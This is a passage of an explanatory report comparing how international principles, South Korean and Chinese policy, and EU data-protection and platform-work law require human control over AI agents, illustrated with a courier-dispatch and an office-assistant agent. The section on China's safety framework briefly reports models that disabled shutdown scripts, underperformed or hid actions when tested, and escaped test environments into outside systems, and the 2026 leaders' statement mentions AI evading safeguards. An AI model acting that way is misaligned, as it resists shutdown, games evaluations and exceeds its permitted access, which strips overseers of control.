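The Act requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to ensure that people manage and supervise it. High-impact systems are those that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Unlike Article 14, the Act does not list what the overseer must be able to do, and it leaves most of the detail to decrees and guidelines. A suspension that costs a courier her income resembles a hiring decision, but the Act does not mention platform work, and a Korean operator could dispute that the duty covers its agent. The duty almost certainly does not cover the office assistant.

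If a company supervises its AI poorly, South Korea's science ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the breach. The ministry can fine the company only if it ignores the order, and the maximum is 30 million won (less than €20,000). For a large company, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for poor oversight is hundreds of times higher. The Korean government has also said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, which means until January 2027 at the earliest. A large platform could easily afford the fine, so the ministry's power to order changes is probably the stronger part of the Korean Act.

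The table puts the five questions to the four texts.

| Text | Who must act? | What specific act or feature? | Can anyone observe compliance? | Penalty | Applied to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | AI actors, according to their roles | A way to override, repair or retire a system, "as appropriate" | Yes, by testing the mechanism | None | No |
| UNESCO, paragraphs 35 and 36 | Mainly governments | Responsibility that always leads to a person or legal entity; a human decision to cede control | Partly, in laws, contracts and settings | None | No |
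| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Safeguards for human rights, with human oversight only as an example | Partly, in states' reports to each other | None for companies | No, not in force by mid-2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI | Human supervision, with details set elsewhere | Yes, through the ministry's investigations | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order | No fines in the first year |

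Governments accepted the strongest language on human control where it bound them least. UNESCO's member states agreed, in a text no court enforces, that only humans may cede control, whereas the treaty's negotiators removed a much more modest right to human review. South Korea is a partial exception because its legislators required human supervision by statute, though the fine for violations is small.

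### Statements between governments in 2026

In September 2026, shortly before the annual debate at the United Nations, a group of national leaders published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, together with the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement remains open to further signatories. The United States and China did not sign, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out, although their companies build most of these models.

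The leaders were reacting to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", a sentence that fails all five questions. The demands that follow are better. The leaders call on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Outsiders could observe whether these demands are met, but there is no penalty if they aren't.

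The leaders want pre-release testing to be "mandatory", but they address the demand to companies, which cannot bind their competitors. The signatories could make testing mandatory at home by passing laws. The demands also concern what developers do before release, so they would not affect how a delivery platform runs its courier agent. The EU's oversight duties would affect that, but the EU postponed them two months before the European Commission endorsed the call.

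The United States and China discussed human control of AI in bilateral talks in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

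In November 2024, the White House's written account of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping recorded that both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not binding either, but it specified which decision humans should control. The word "involved" in Bessent's version could describe an officer who approves each strike, or one who switched on an autonomous system a week earlier and has not supervised it since. The two governments have no agreed text to consult if they disagree about which they meant.

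## Human control in Chinese policy

China's account of the Shenzhen talks in November 2026 repeated the phrase "always under human control", which Chinese officials have applied to AI since 2021. The phrase appears in ethical norms from that year, a diplomatic initiative from 2023 and a safety framework from September 2026. None of these texts explains how to divide decisions between a person and an agent. Three Chinese government bodies addressed that question in a May 2026 policy document on agents.

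### From users' rights to developers' duties

*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, comes closest to treating control as something an individual has. Article 3 gives people the right to accept or reject an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or terminate an AI system's operation at any time. The norms also make humans ultimately responsible. CSET, the American research centre that translated them, notes that they specify neither enforcement nor punishments.

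The norms also don't specify who holds these rights. Suppose the courier platform operated in Chengdu. A courier could reject the agent's service by deleting the app, but she would hardly have the right to shut down the system for every courier and restaurant in the city, so the right to terminate presumably belongs to the operator. Under the norms, suppliers should offer alternatives "as necessary" to vulnerable and special groups. This would probably help an elderly customer who can't use the app more than a courier who would prefer a human dispatcher.

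Even so, the norms were more specific than anything before them. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank Merics, told the South China Morning Post that the government had previously published only high-level principles on AI ethics.

By 2023 China was promoting human control abroad. Its ambassador stressed the principle at the UN Security Council in July, according to the summary in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). That October, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called on "R&D entities" to ensure that AI always remains under human control and to build technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. The Initiative omits the rights to refuse, leave and terminate, and instead makes control a developer's responsibility, alongside making AI explainable and its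 data accurate.

The Initiative is a proposal to other governments, so China needed a more technical document at home. The task went to TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) in September 2024 with the stated aim of implementing the Initiative. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that a second version followed a year later, with finer categories of risk and principles for grading them. According to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026.

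Agents are much more prominent in the new version. The fifth principle in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is about preventing loss of control. It mentions agents whose behaviour gets out of hand, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI stays under human control. A section on agents lists four kinds of risk:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals the agent's login, or the agent has more access than it needs.
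- **Planning:** the agent misunderstands the task, or an attacker replaces its goal.
- **Tools:** an attacker tampers with a tool or with the data it returns.
- **Memory:** the agent stores false or sensitive information.

The framework also describes incidents from industry reports. When told to shut down, some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task. Others recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed their actions. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

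This differs noticeably from the mood a few months earlier. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a commentary on the May document, describes many Chinese experts as sceptical of such scenarios. In their view, people can always impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. These are good limits. For example, a credit ceiling of 500 yuan would stop the office assistant from emptying a bank account, whatever its model generated. But a shutdown mechanism is less reassuring if a model can edit the script that runs it.

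Version 3.0 is not mandatory. In an interview reproduced in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. In 2026 TC260 also published voluntary ethics guidelines, which Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft. Jiang and Shi (2026), in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*, quote their statement that "leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". The guidelines recommend keeping human judgement, supervision, intervention and correction in "key processes", so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. At least for now, the companies that helped draft the guidelines will also decide which of their own processes are key.

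### The three classes of decision

The Implementation Opinions on agents, dated 8 May 2026, come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Most of the document's 38 items promote agents. The document lists 19 fields of application, including power grids, courts and childcare.

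Item 6 deals with decisions. In Geopolitechs' translation, it calls for clear boundaries between three classes:

- decisions reserved exclusively for the user
- decisions that require the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may take autonomously

Users keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously, and they keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over those actions. The agent may not exceed what the user has authorised.

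This is more useful than a general call for human control because it reflects an agent's need for different permissions for different actions. It also applies to every agent, including the office assistant, which the EU AI Act's oversight duties do not cover.

But item 6 doesn't place any decision in a class. It calls for the boundaries to be defined, without naming who should define them or setting a deadline. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, overstated what the document does when he told the state-run Global Times that it "clearly defines the boundary" between agents and users. In the same comments, reported by Ma and Zhang (2026) in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, he describes the user's final say as a right to veto the agent's decisions.

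A user can veto an agent's action before or after it happens. An agent that had to wait for a possible veto each time would not be autonomous in any useful sense, so the final say over autonomous actions must usually mean that the user can stop or undo them later. Irreversible actions should therefore not be in the autonomous class, or the user would have no effective veto where one is needed. Item 6 does not include this restriction, although UNESCO's Recommendation calls for final human determination over irreversible decisions.

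"Authorisation" has a similar gap. It covers both an employee approving one payment of 3,000 yuan to one supplier and an employee clicking "allow all" when she installs the assistant and never seeing a request again. The right to know is just as broad, since a company could meet it by sending a message before each act or by keeping a log that nobody opens.

The table sorts the two example agents' actions as sensibly as the text allows, treating the operator and the firm as the users.

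| Act | Probable class | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Courier agent offers an order | Autonomous | Whether it may use a courier's past refusals |
| Courier agent changes pay per delivery | Authorisation, within a range the operator sets | How wide the range may be |
| Courier agent suspends an account | Reserved for the operator, or authorised in advance | Whether the operator may choose freely between the two |
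| Office assistant finds a meeting date | Autonomous | Which emails it may read on the way |
| Office assistant books a refundable train | Autonomous, within a budget | Who sets the budget, the firm or the employee |
| Office assistant emails the supplier | Authorisation | Whether one permission covers later emails |
| Office assistant pays an invoice | Authorisation for each payment | Whether a standing permission is enough |
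| Office assistant connects to a new payment service | Reserved for the firm | Whether a software update counts as the agent's act |

The largest gap is in the meaning of "user". For the office assistant, it could mean the employee who types the request or the firm that pays for the software, and the two may disagree. If the firm authorised the assistant to read every employee's inbox, the firm would have the final say even if an employee objected.

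The problem is worse for the couriers, who use the app and so could claim to be users. But a final say over the agent's actions would let a courier who had stolen food reverse her own suspension, which the ministries almost certainly didn't intend. If the operator is the user, item 6 protects the operator from its own agent but does nothing for the people the agent suspends. None of the other items restricts an agent that sets a worker's pay, though one warns against "algorithmic exploitation" in general terms and another encourages agents that help with labour arbitration and unpaid wages.

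Older laws would give a courier in Chengdu more protection. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explains that Chinese law already covered agents in October 2025 if they worked as, for example, recommendation algorithms or generative AI. Rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 require platforms that dispatch workers to protect the workers' pay and rest. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse one made solely by automated means. Unlike item 6, the 2021 law gives these rights to the person the decision affects, whether or not she counts as the agent's user.

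### Two tiers of governance

Item 11 divides agents by field of use and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the authority for the sector decide which uses are allowed. They can also require companies to register a product, have it tested or recall it. In lower-risk fields, companies assess their own compliance and report information, while industry associations and distribution platforms police the agents.

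The text gives "daily entertainment and office work" as examples of lower-risk fields, so the office assistant is in the lighter tier. This makes sense for train bookings but less sense for payments, since "office work" can include transferring a firm's entire balance. Geopolitechs expects an ordinary office agent to need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection, logs and controls for the employer, and an agent that controls financial risk to face heavier requirements. An assistant that pays invoices has features of both kinds of agent.

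The courier agent is harder to place because the Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. They mention healthcare, transport, media and public security as fields for mandatory standards. A regulator could classify food delivery as transport, or equally as an everyday consumer service. In the second case, the operator would assess its own agent and be unlikely to conclude that automatic suspensions are a problem.

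A recall could be a strong remedy for agents in the stricter tier, because a provider can remove a function from every copy of an agent within hours, while a car maker has to get its vehicles back to a garage. If the authorities placed the courier agent in this tier, they could order the provider to remove its access to the account system. They could also refuse to permit automatic suspensions in the first place. Regulators would then be exercising human command in Catelijne Muller's sense.

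### The legal force of the Opinions

The official sources do not support the claim, made in some secondary accounts, that the Opinions are enforceable from 15 July 2026. The government's English notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "implementation guidelines" and mentions no start date. The Opinions contain neither a penalty clause nor a date on which duties begin. Many of their provisions use verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "study", so a company could hardly violate them.

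The date belongs to another document, the interim measures on human-like interactive services, such as AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. Those measures require platforms to prevent addiction, verify the identity of minors and review content. The two documents are easy to confuse because commentators discuss them together. In *China's new AI rules*, for instance, Zhao presents new rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments of July 2026.

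The regulator's explanation of the Opinions fits the view that they direct policy. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes them as a concrete measure for carrying out "AI+", a national programme to spread AI through the economy. The programme aims for an adoption rate above 70% for agents and similar products by 2027. The official also names unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks. Local officials therefore have instructions to make agents safe and a numerical target for their adoption. They will probably give more attention to the target because it is easier to measure.

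A company that ignored item 6 could still be penalised if its agent violated a binding law on data, content or consumer protection, and officials might use the Opinions to decide which companies to inspect. Binding rules may follow, as the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A law could make the three classes a real limit by listing, for example, payments above a certain amount as decisions that always need fresh authorisation.

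### Enforcement in 2026

Chinese authorities enforce AI rules on a large scale. By early September 2026, a national campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and taken action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors.

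Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a visible or embedded label. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement partly to this requirement. Xinhua's totals do not separate missing labels from other violations, so they can't be used to tell how often companies broke the labelling rule. A label tells people that a machine produced something but doesn't let them stop the machine.

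On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms. The Chinese word for agent, *zhinengti*, also covers characters that users create on a chatbot platform. Ma and Zhang describe violations such as fake official accounts, extreme role-play and the unauthorised collection of personal data, and MiniMax removed agents that facilitated sports gambling. Many of the 14,000 were probably closer to chatbots with a name and a personality than to the courier agent.

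The same ambiguity affects the best-known withdrawals of the year. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's most popular AI services, both announced that they would shut down their personalised agents on 15 July. Doubao gave users time to export their conversations and said it would delete the data on 15 October. There are at least three explanations:

1. Doubao itself cited a "product adjustment".
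2. The shutdown coincided with the start of the measures on human-like services, and the Global Times headline presents it as compliance with regulation.
3. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, thought the companies wanted to prevent abuse by third parties and also to spend less on products that earned little.

The date is good evidence for the regulatory explanation. Even if two competitors had both lost interest in an unprofitable product, they would be unlikely to end it by chance on the same day, which was also the day the new duties began. The commercial explanation can still be partly right, because identity checks and anti-addiction systems cost money that a company may not want to spend on a product that earns little. ByteDance had not given up on agents in general, as it had launched a paid version of Doubao with agent capabilities in June.

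None of this enforcement shows a regulator defending a user's final say. According to Xinhua, the penalties that the Cyberspace Administration published from its campaign concern impersonation, sexual material and harm to minors. They do not include an agent that exceeded its authorisation, hid an action from its user or ignored a veto. In the Doubao case, users did not have the final say. The shutdown went ahead although some of them objected to losing companions they had talked to for a long time. That may have been right for children who had become dependent on the companions.

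### Control by the user or by the state

Human control of an agent could mean that the agent obeys its user or that it obeys a government official. Chinese policy contains evidence for both readings.

The rights in the 2021 norms support reading "control" as including user control, as does item 6, which gives users knowledge of what the agent does and authority over it. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework adds some support, because it lists a model's refusal of user instructions as a risk and criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models partly because users cannot adjust them. There would have been little reason to mention either problem if "control" meant only state control.

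The evidence for state control is broader. The user's authority under item 6 applies only within laws, "social morality" and ethical norms, and under item 5 agents should follow "mainstream societal values". Every country puts users under its laws, but morality and mainstream values are much less definite, and in China officials have the power to interpret them. The Opinions also describe platforms that would register agents and their digital identities. In June 2026 China's market regulator published a national standard with a unified identity system for all agents (Cao 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*).

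Xi Jinping's use of "controllable" fits this reading. In an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, quoted by DigiChina, he linked safe, reliable and controllable AI to laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, which are all tasks for the state. The 2023 Initiative likewise opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". About two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus, which China Policy takes as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive.

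The state also uses AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence* encourage government offices to use it for paperwork, forecasts and more effective surveillance. The Opinions list "public opinion guidance" among the tasks for agents. When a government office runs such an agent, the user with the final say is the state itself, and the residents whom the agent monitors have no control over it.

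Some of this evidence supports more than one reading. An identity system could help the authorities trace a dissident's agent, but it could also help a firm find out whose agent took its card details. Users and officials also often want the same result, such as stopping the office assistant from paying a forged invoice.

The two readings give different answers when the user wants something that officials do not. Suppose an employee in Shanghai asks the office assistant to summarise foreign news reports that the authorities restrict and email the summaries to her colleagues. She has authorised every step and can read everything it sends. Under item 6, the assistant should still refuse, because she can authorise only what the law allows. The state sets those limits and can narrow them.

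The state also has far more power to enforce its control than users have to enforce theirs. Regulators can delete content, close accounts, block takeovers and, in sensitive sectors, decide whether anyone may use an agent for a given purpose. Users have only a promise in a policy document, with no penalty for breaking it. A regulator that can forbid a use limits an agent more firmly than a dashboard does, so Chinese policy isn't weak on autonomous agents. But the limit protects people only where officials choose to apply it. The couriers in Chengdu would need regulators to take up their suspensions, because the operator most likely has the final say under item 6.

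## Decisions that the law reserves for a human

Two EU laws require a human to make certain decisions about a person, and both let that person complain or sue if a machine made the decision instead. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and public bodies in every field. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive protects only people who work through platforms, but its rule is stricter. Neither law mentions AI agents or depends on how a system works, so the same rules cover a simple rating threshold and a large language model. Courts and regulators have applied Article 22 in cases about borrowers, taxi drivers and couriers.

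### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example. An agent that picks which of two couriers collects a pizza also decides without a human, but the courier who misses the order loses a few euros at most, so Article 22 is unlikely to apply.

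A company may still automate a significant decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains safeguards for the person.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Without an exception, a human has to decide before the courier agent closes an account. Under these exceptions, the agent may close the account itself, and a human has to review the case afterwards if the courier asks.

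The operator would probably try the contract exception, arguing that it can't manage thousands of couriers by hand. But European data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a company can't rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work. Consent is even less promising because it has to be freely given, and a courier who can't work until she ticks a box has little choice.

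The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act's maximum for poor human oversight, and authorities can already impose it.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision.

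The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

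They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. This matters for couriers, who may not know that software suspended them and so couldn't be expected to object in time.

The judgment matters for agents because they often act on the output of other software. Suppose the courier platform buys fraud scores from a specialist firm, and its agent suspends nearly every courier who scores above 0.8. The firm could not defend itself by saying it had only supplied a number. The same reasoning could apply when one agent requests an assessment from another and then follows it. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the judgment would apply if the platform followed the score in seven cases out of ten.

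In February 2025, the Court explained what a company must tell the person affected. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to an authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

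National bodies have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several cases. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under the article. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

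### Real and symbolic review

A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, so many disputes are about what that person actually did. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities warn companies against "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud. It told the court that software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that its staff in Kraków then examined each case. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

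Uber had not made clear to the appeal judges what qualifications or knowledge the staff in Kraków had, and no one had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The court concluded that the human part in it was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber therefore had to explain to the drivers how it had reached the decisions. In October 2023, a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not properly explained the decisions to two of the drivers.

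The ruling put the practical burden of proving human review on the company, which has the records and knows who reviewed each case. If the courier platform claims that a manager approves each suspension, a judge can ask what she saw on her screen, what training she had and whether she had ever restored an account. The ruling didn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how often she must disagree with the software.

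The drivers' cases also covered decisions less drastic than closing an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court found that Ola used software alone to decide on deductions from drivers' earnings for invalid trips. The appeal court also treated some of the companies' methods of allocating rides and setting pay as automated decisions with significant effects. An operator therefore can't assume that Article 22 covers only suspensions.

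In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance with a more detailed test. According to PPC Land, the draft would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it. The second requirement goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act.

### The fines on Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority has fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, twice, including €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho scored its roughly 19,000 riders with an "excellence system" that gave those with higher scores first choice of delivery slots. It had not properly informed riders about the system, checked that the results were accurate and fair, or given riders a way to obtain human intervention and contest decisions, some of which excluded them from work.

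The 2024 fine of €5 million followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a young rider killed in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. After his death, the platform sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account because he had broken its terms. The authority investigated and found that the company had unlawfully processed the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again objected to the automated scoring and assignment of orders, and found that the app had shared riders' locations with other companies, even when the riders weren't working. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages and banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identity.

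Foodinho's rider scores are similar to the acceptance rates and customer ratings that the courier agent uses. Foodinho could not rely on arguing that it had left everyone's account open, because riders with poor scores found the best slots already taken.

### The Uber fine of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the second largest under the GDPR. The case began in France, where more than 170 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

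Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud, for example after an unnecessary detour. It also deactivated accounts with low ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority CNIL, attributes the finding against Uber to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber also failed to tell drivers adequately that software was making them. Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026) quotes at length a statement in which the Dutch authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

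Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low ratings.

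That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. It also weakens any claim that Uber needed automation, because one employee could easily have examined all 126 deactivations, about one every three days. If Uber can prove on appeal that people did examine them, the finding on permanent deactivations should be overturned. In *Uber fined €825M* (2026), IO+ expects the appeal to clarify the line between software that flags a case for a person and software whose recommendation is in practice the decision.

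The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's turnover in 2025, less than half the maximum, but Uber may never pay all of it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies. A fine doesn't compensate drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

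### The data reform has not changed Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in the data protection part of its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. The proposal would have turned the right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It also stated that a company could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land thinks the analysis in the Uber case would have been different under that text. That is probably true of the suspensions, though Uber would still have had to inform its drivers.

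The member states resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop them. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, explained its second draft in a note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). This draft keeps the prohibition "with limited exemptions" and still treats it as a right. But a new recital would make the contract exception easier to use, because a company would no longer have to show that only an automated decision would work.

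The operator could rely on this recital to argue that automatic suspensions are necessary for its contracts, even though a manager could decide each one. If a court agreed, the couriers would lose the right to have a human make the decision, though they would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of its press release *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has a position of its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February. Article 22 therefore still had its original wording in early December 2026.

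### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision of "equivalent detriment". The sentence closes several gaps that Article 22 leaves open:

- It has no exceptions for contracts or consent.
- The worker doesn't have to show that a suspension affected her significantly, so an hour's suspension counts too.
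- It also protects the self-employed. Other parts of the Directive help workers claim employee status, but couriers don't need that status to benefit from Article 10(5).

The rest of Article 10 requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, and to give them the training and authority to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The AI Act has no equivalent protection. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers, and must involve their representatives in the evaluation.

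Article 11 lets the worker ask for an explanation after a decision and speak to a contact person who has the authority to discuss the case. If the platform suspends her, it must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.

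Some self-employed couriers may not have these rights. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) points out that Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on complaints and ranking. Whether a courier is a business user depends on whether she offers her services to consumers through the platform or works for the platform itself. Many disputes about employee status concern the same question. The exclusion doesn't extend to Article 10(5), so a human must still make any decision to suspend her.

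Her alternative protection may also shrink. The European Commission's data reform would repeal the 2019 regulation, but the Council's April draft would keep some of it indefinitely, including the rules on ranking.

Data protection authorities enforce these articles as far as they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. An authority that has investigated automatic suspensions under Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore use the same staff and methods to enforce the Directive.

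### Four countries out of 27

EUobserver reported on 3 December 2026 that all but four member states had missed the previous day's deadline for writing the Directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Unions warned that other countries planned to weaken their existing labour laws. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

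Eight other countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. France's labour minister had already said that the country would be late.

A courier in a country that is late in writing the Directive into national law usually can't sue a private platform for breaching it, because under EU case law directives bind private companies only through national law. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, but they can't add rules that parliament hasn't passed. The courier could in principle claim damages from the state for failing to act, but that is slow and expensive for someone who has just lost her income.

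Suppose the courier agent runs in Milan and Berlin and suspends one courier in each city. The courier in Milan can rely on Italy's version of Article 10(5), and the operator's only real defence is that a human made the decision. The courier in Berlin can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but the operator can argue that the suspension was too short to be significant or was necessary for the contract.

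On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to implement the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). If they don't, it can take them to court. It usually first sends a letter of formal notice, giving the government two months to reply, as it did in September for several other directives (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli recall that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. Such fines put pressure on governments, but the money goes to the EU, not the workers.

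### What the courier agent may do alone

The table shows how far each law lets the agent go without a person. The Directive's column assumes a country that has implemented it.

| Act | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an order to the nearest courier | Alone | Alone, if the platform has explained the main criteria |
| Makes small changes to pay per delivery | Probably alone | Alone, but the courier can ask for an explanation |
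| Cuts a courier's pay sharply for weeks | Recommendation only, unless an exception applies | Recommendation only if the cut is as harmful as a suspension |
| Withholds delivery slots from couriers who decline orders | Recommendation only if the loss of income is significant and no exception applies | Recommendation only if this restricts the account or is as harmful |
| Suspends an account for suspected fraud | Recommendation only, unless an exception applies | Recommendation only |
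| Closes an account | Recommendation only, unless an exception applies | Recommendation only |

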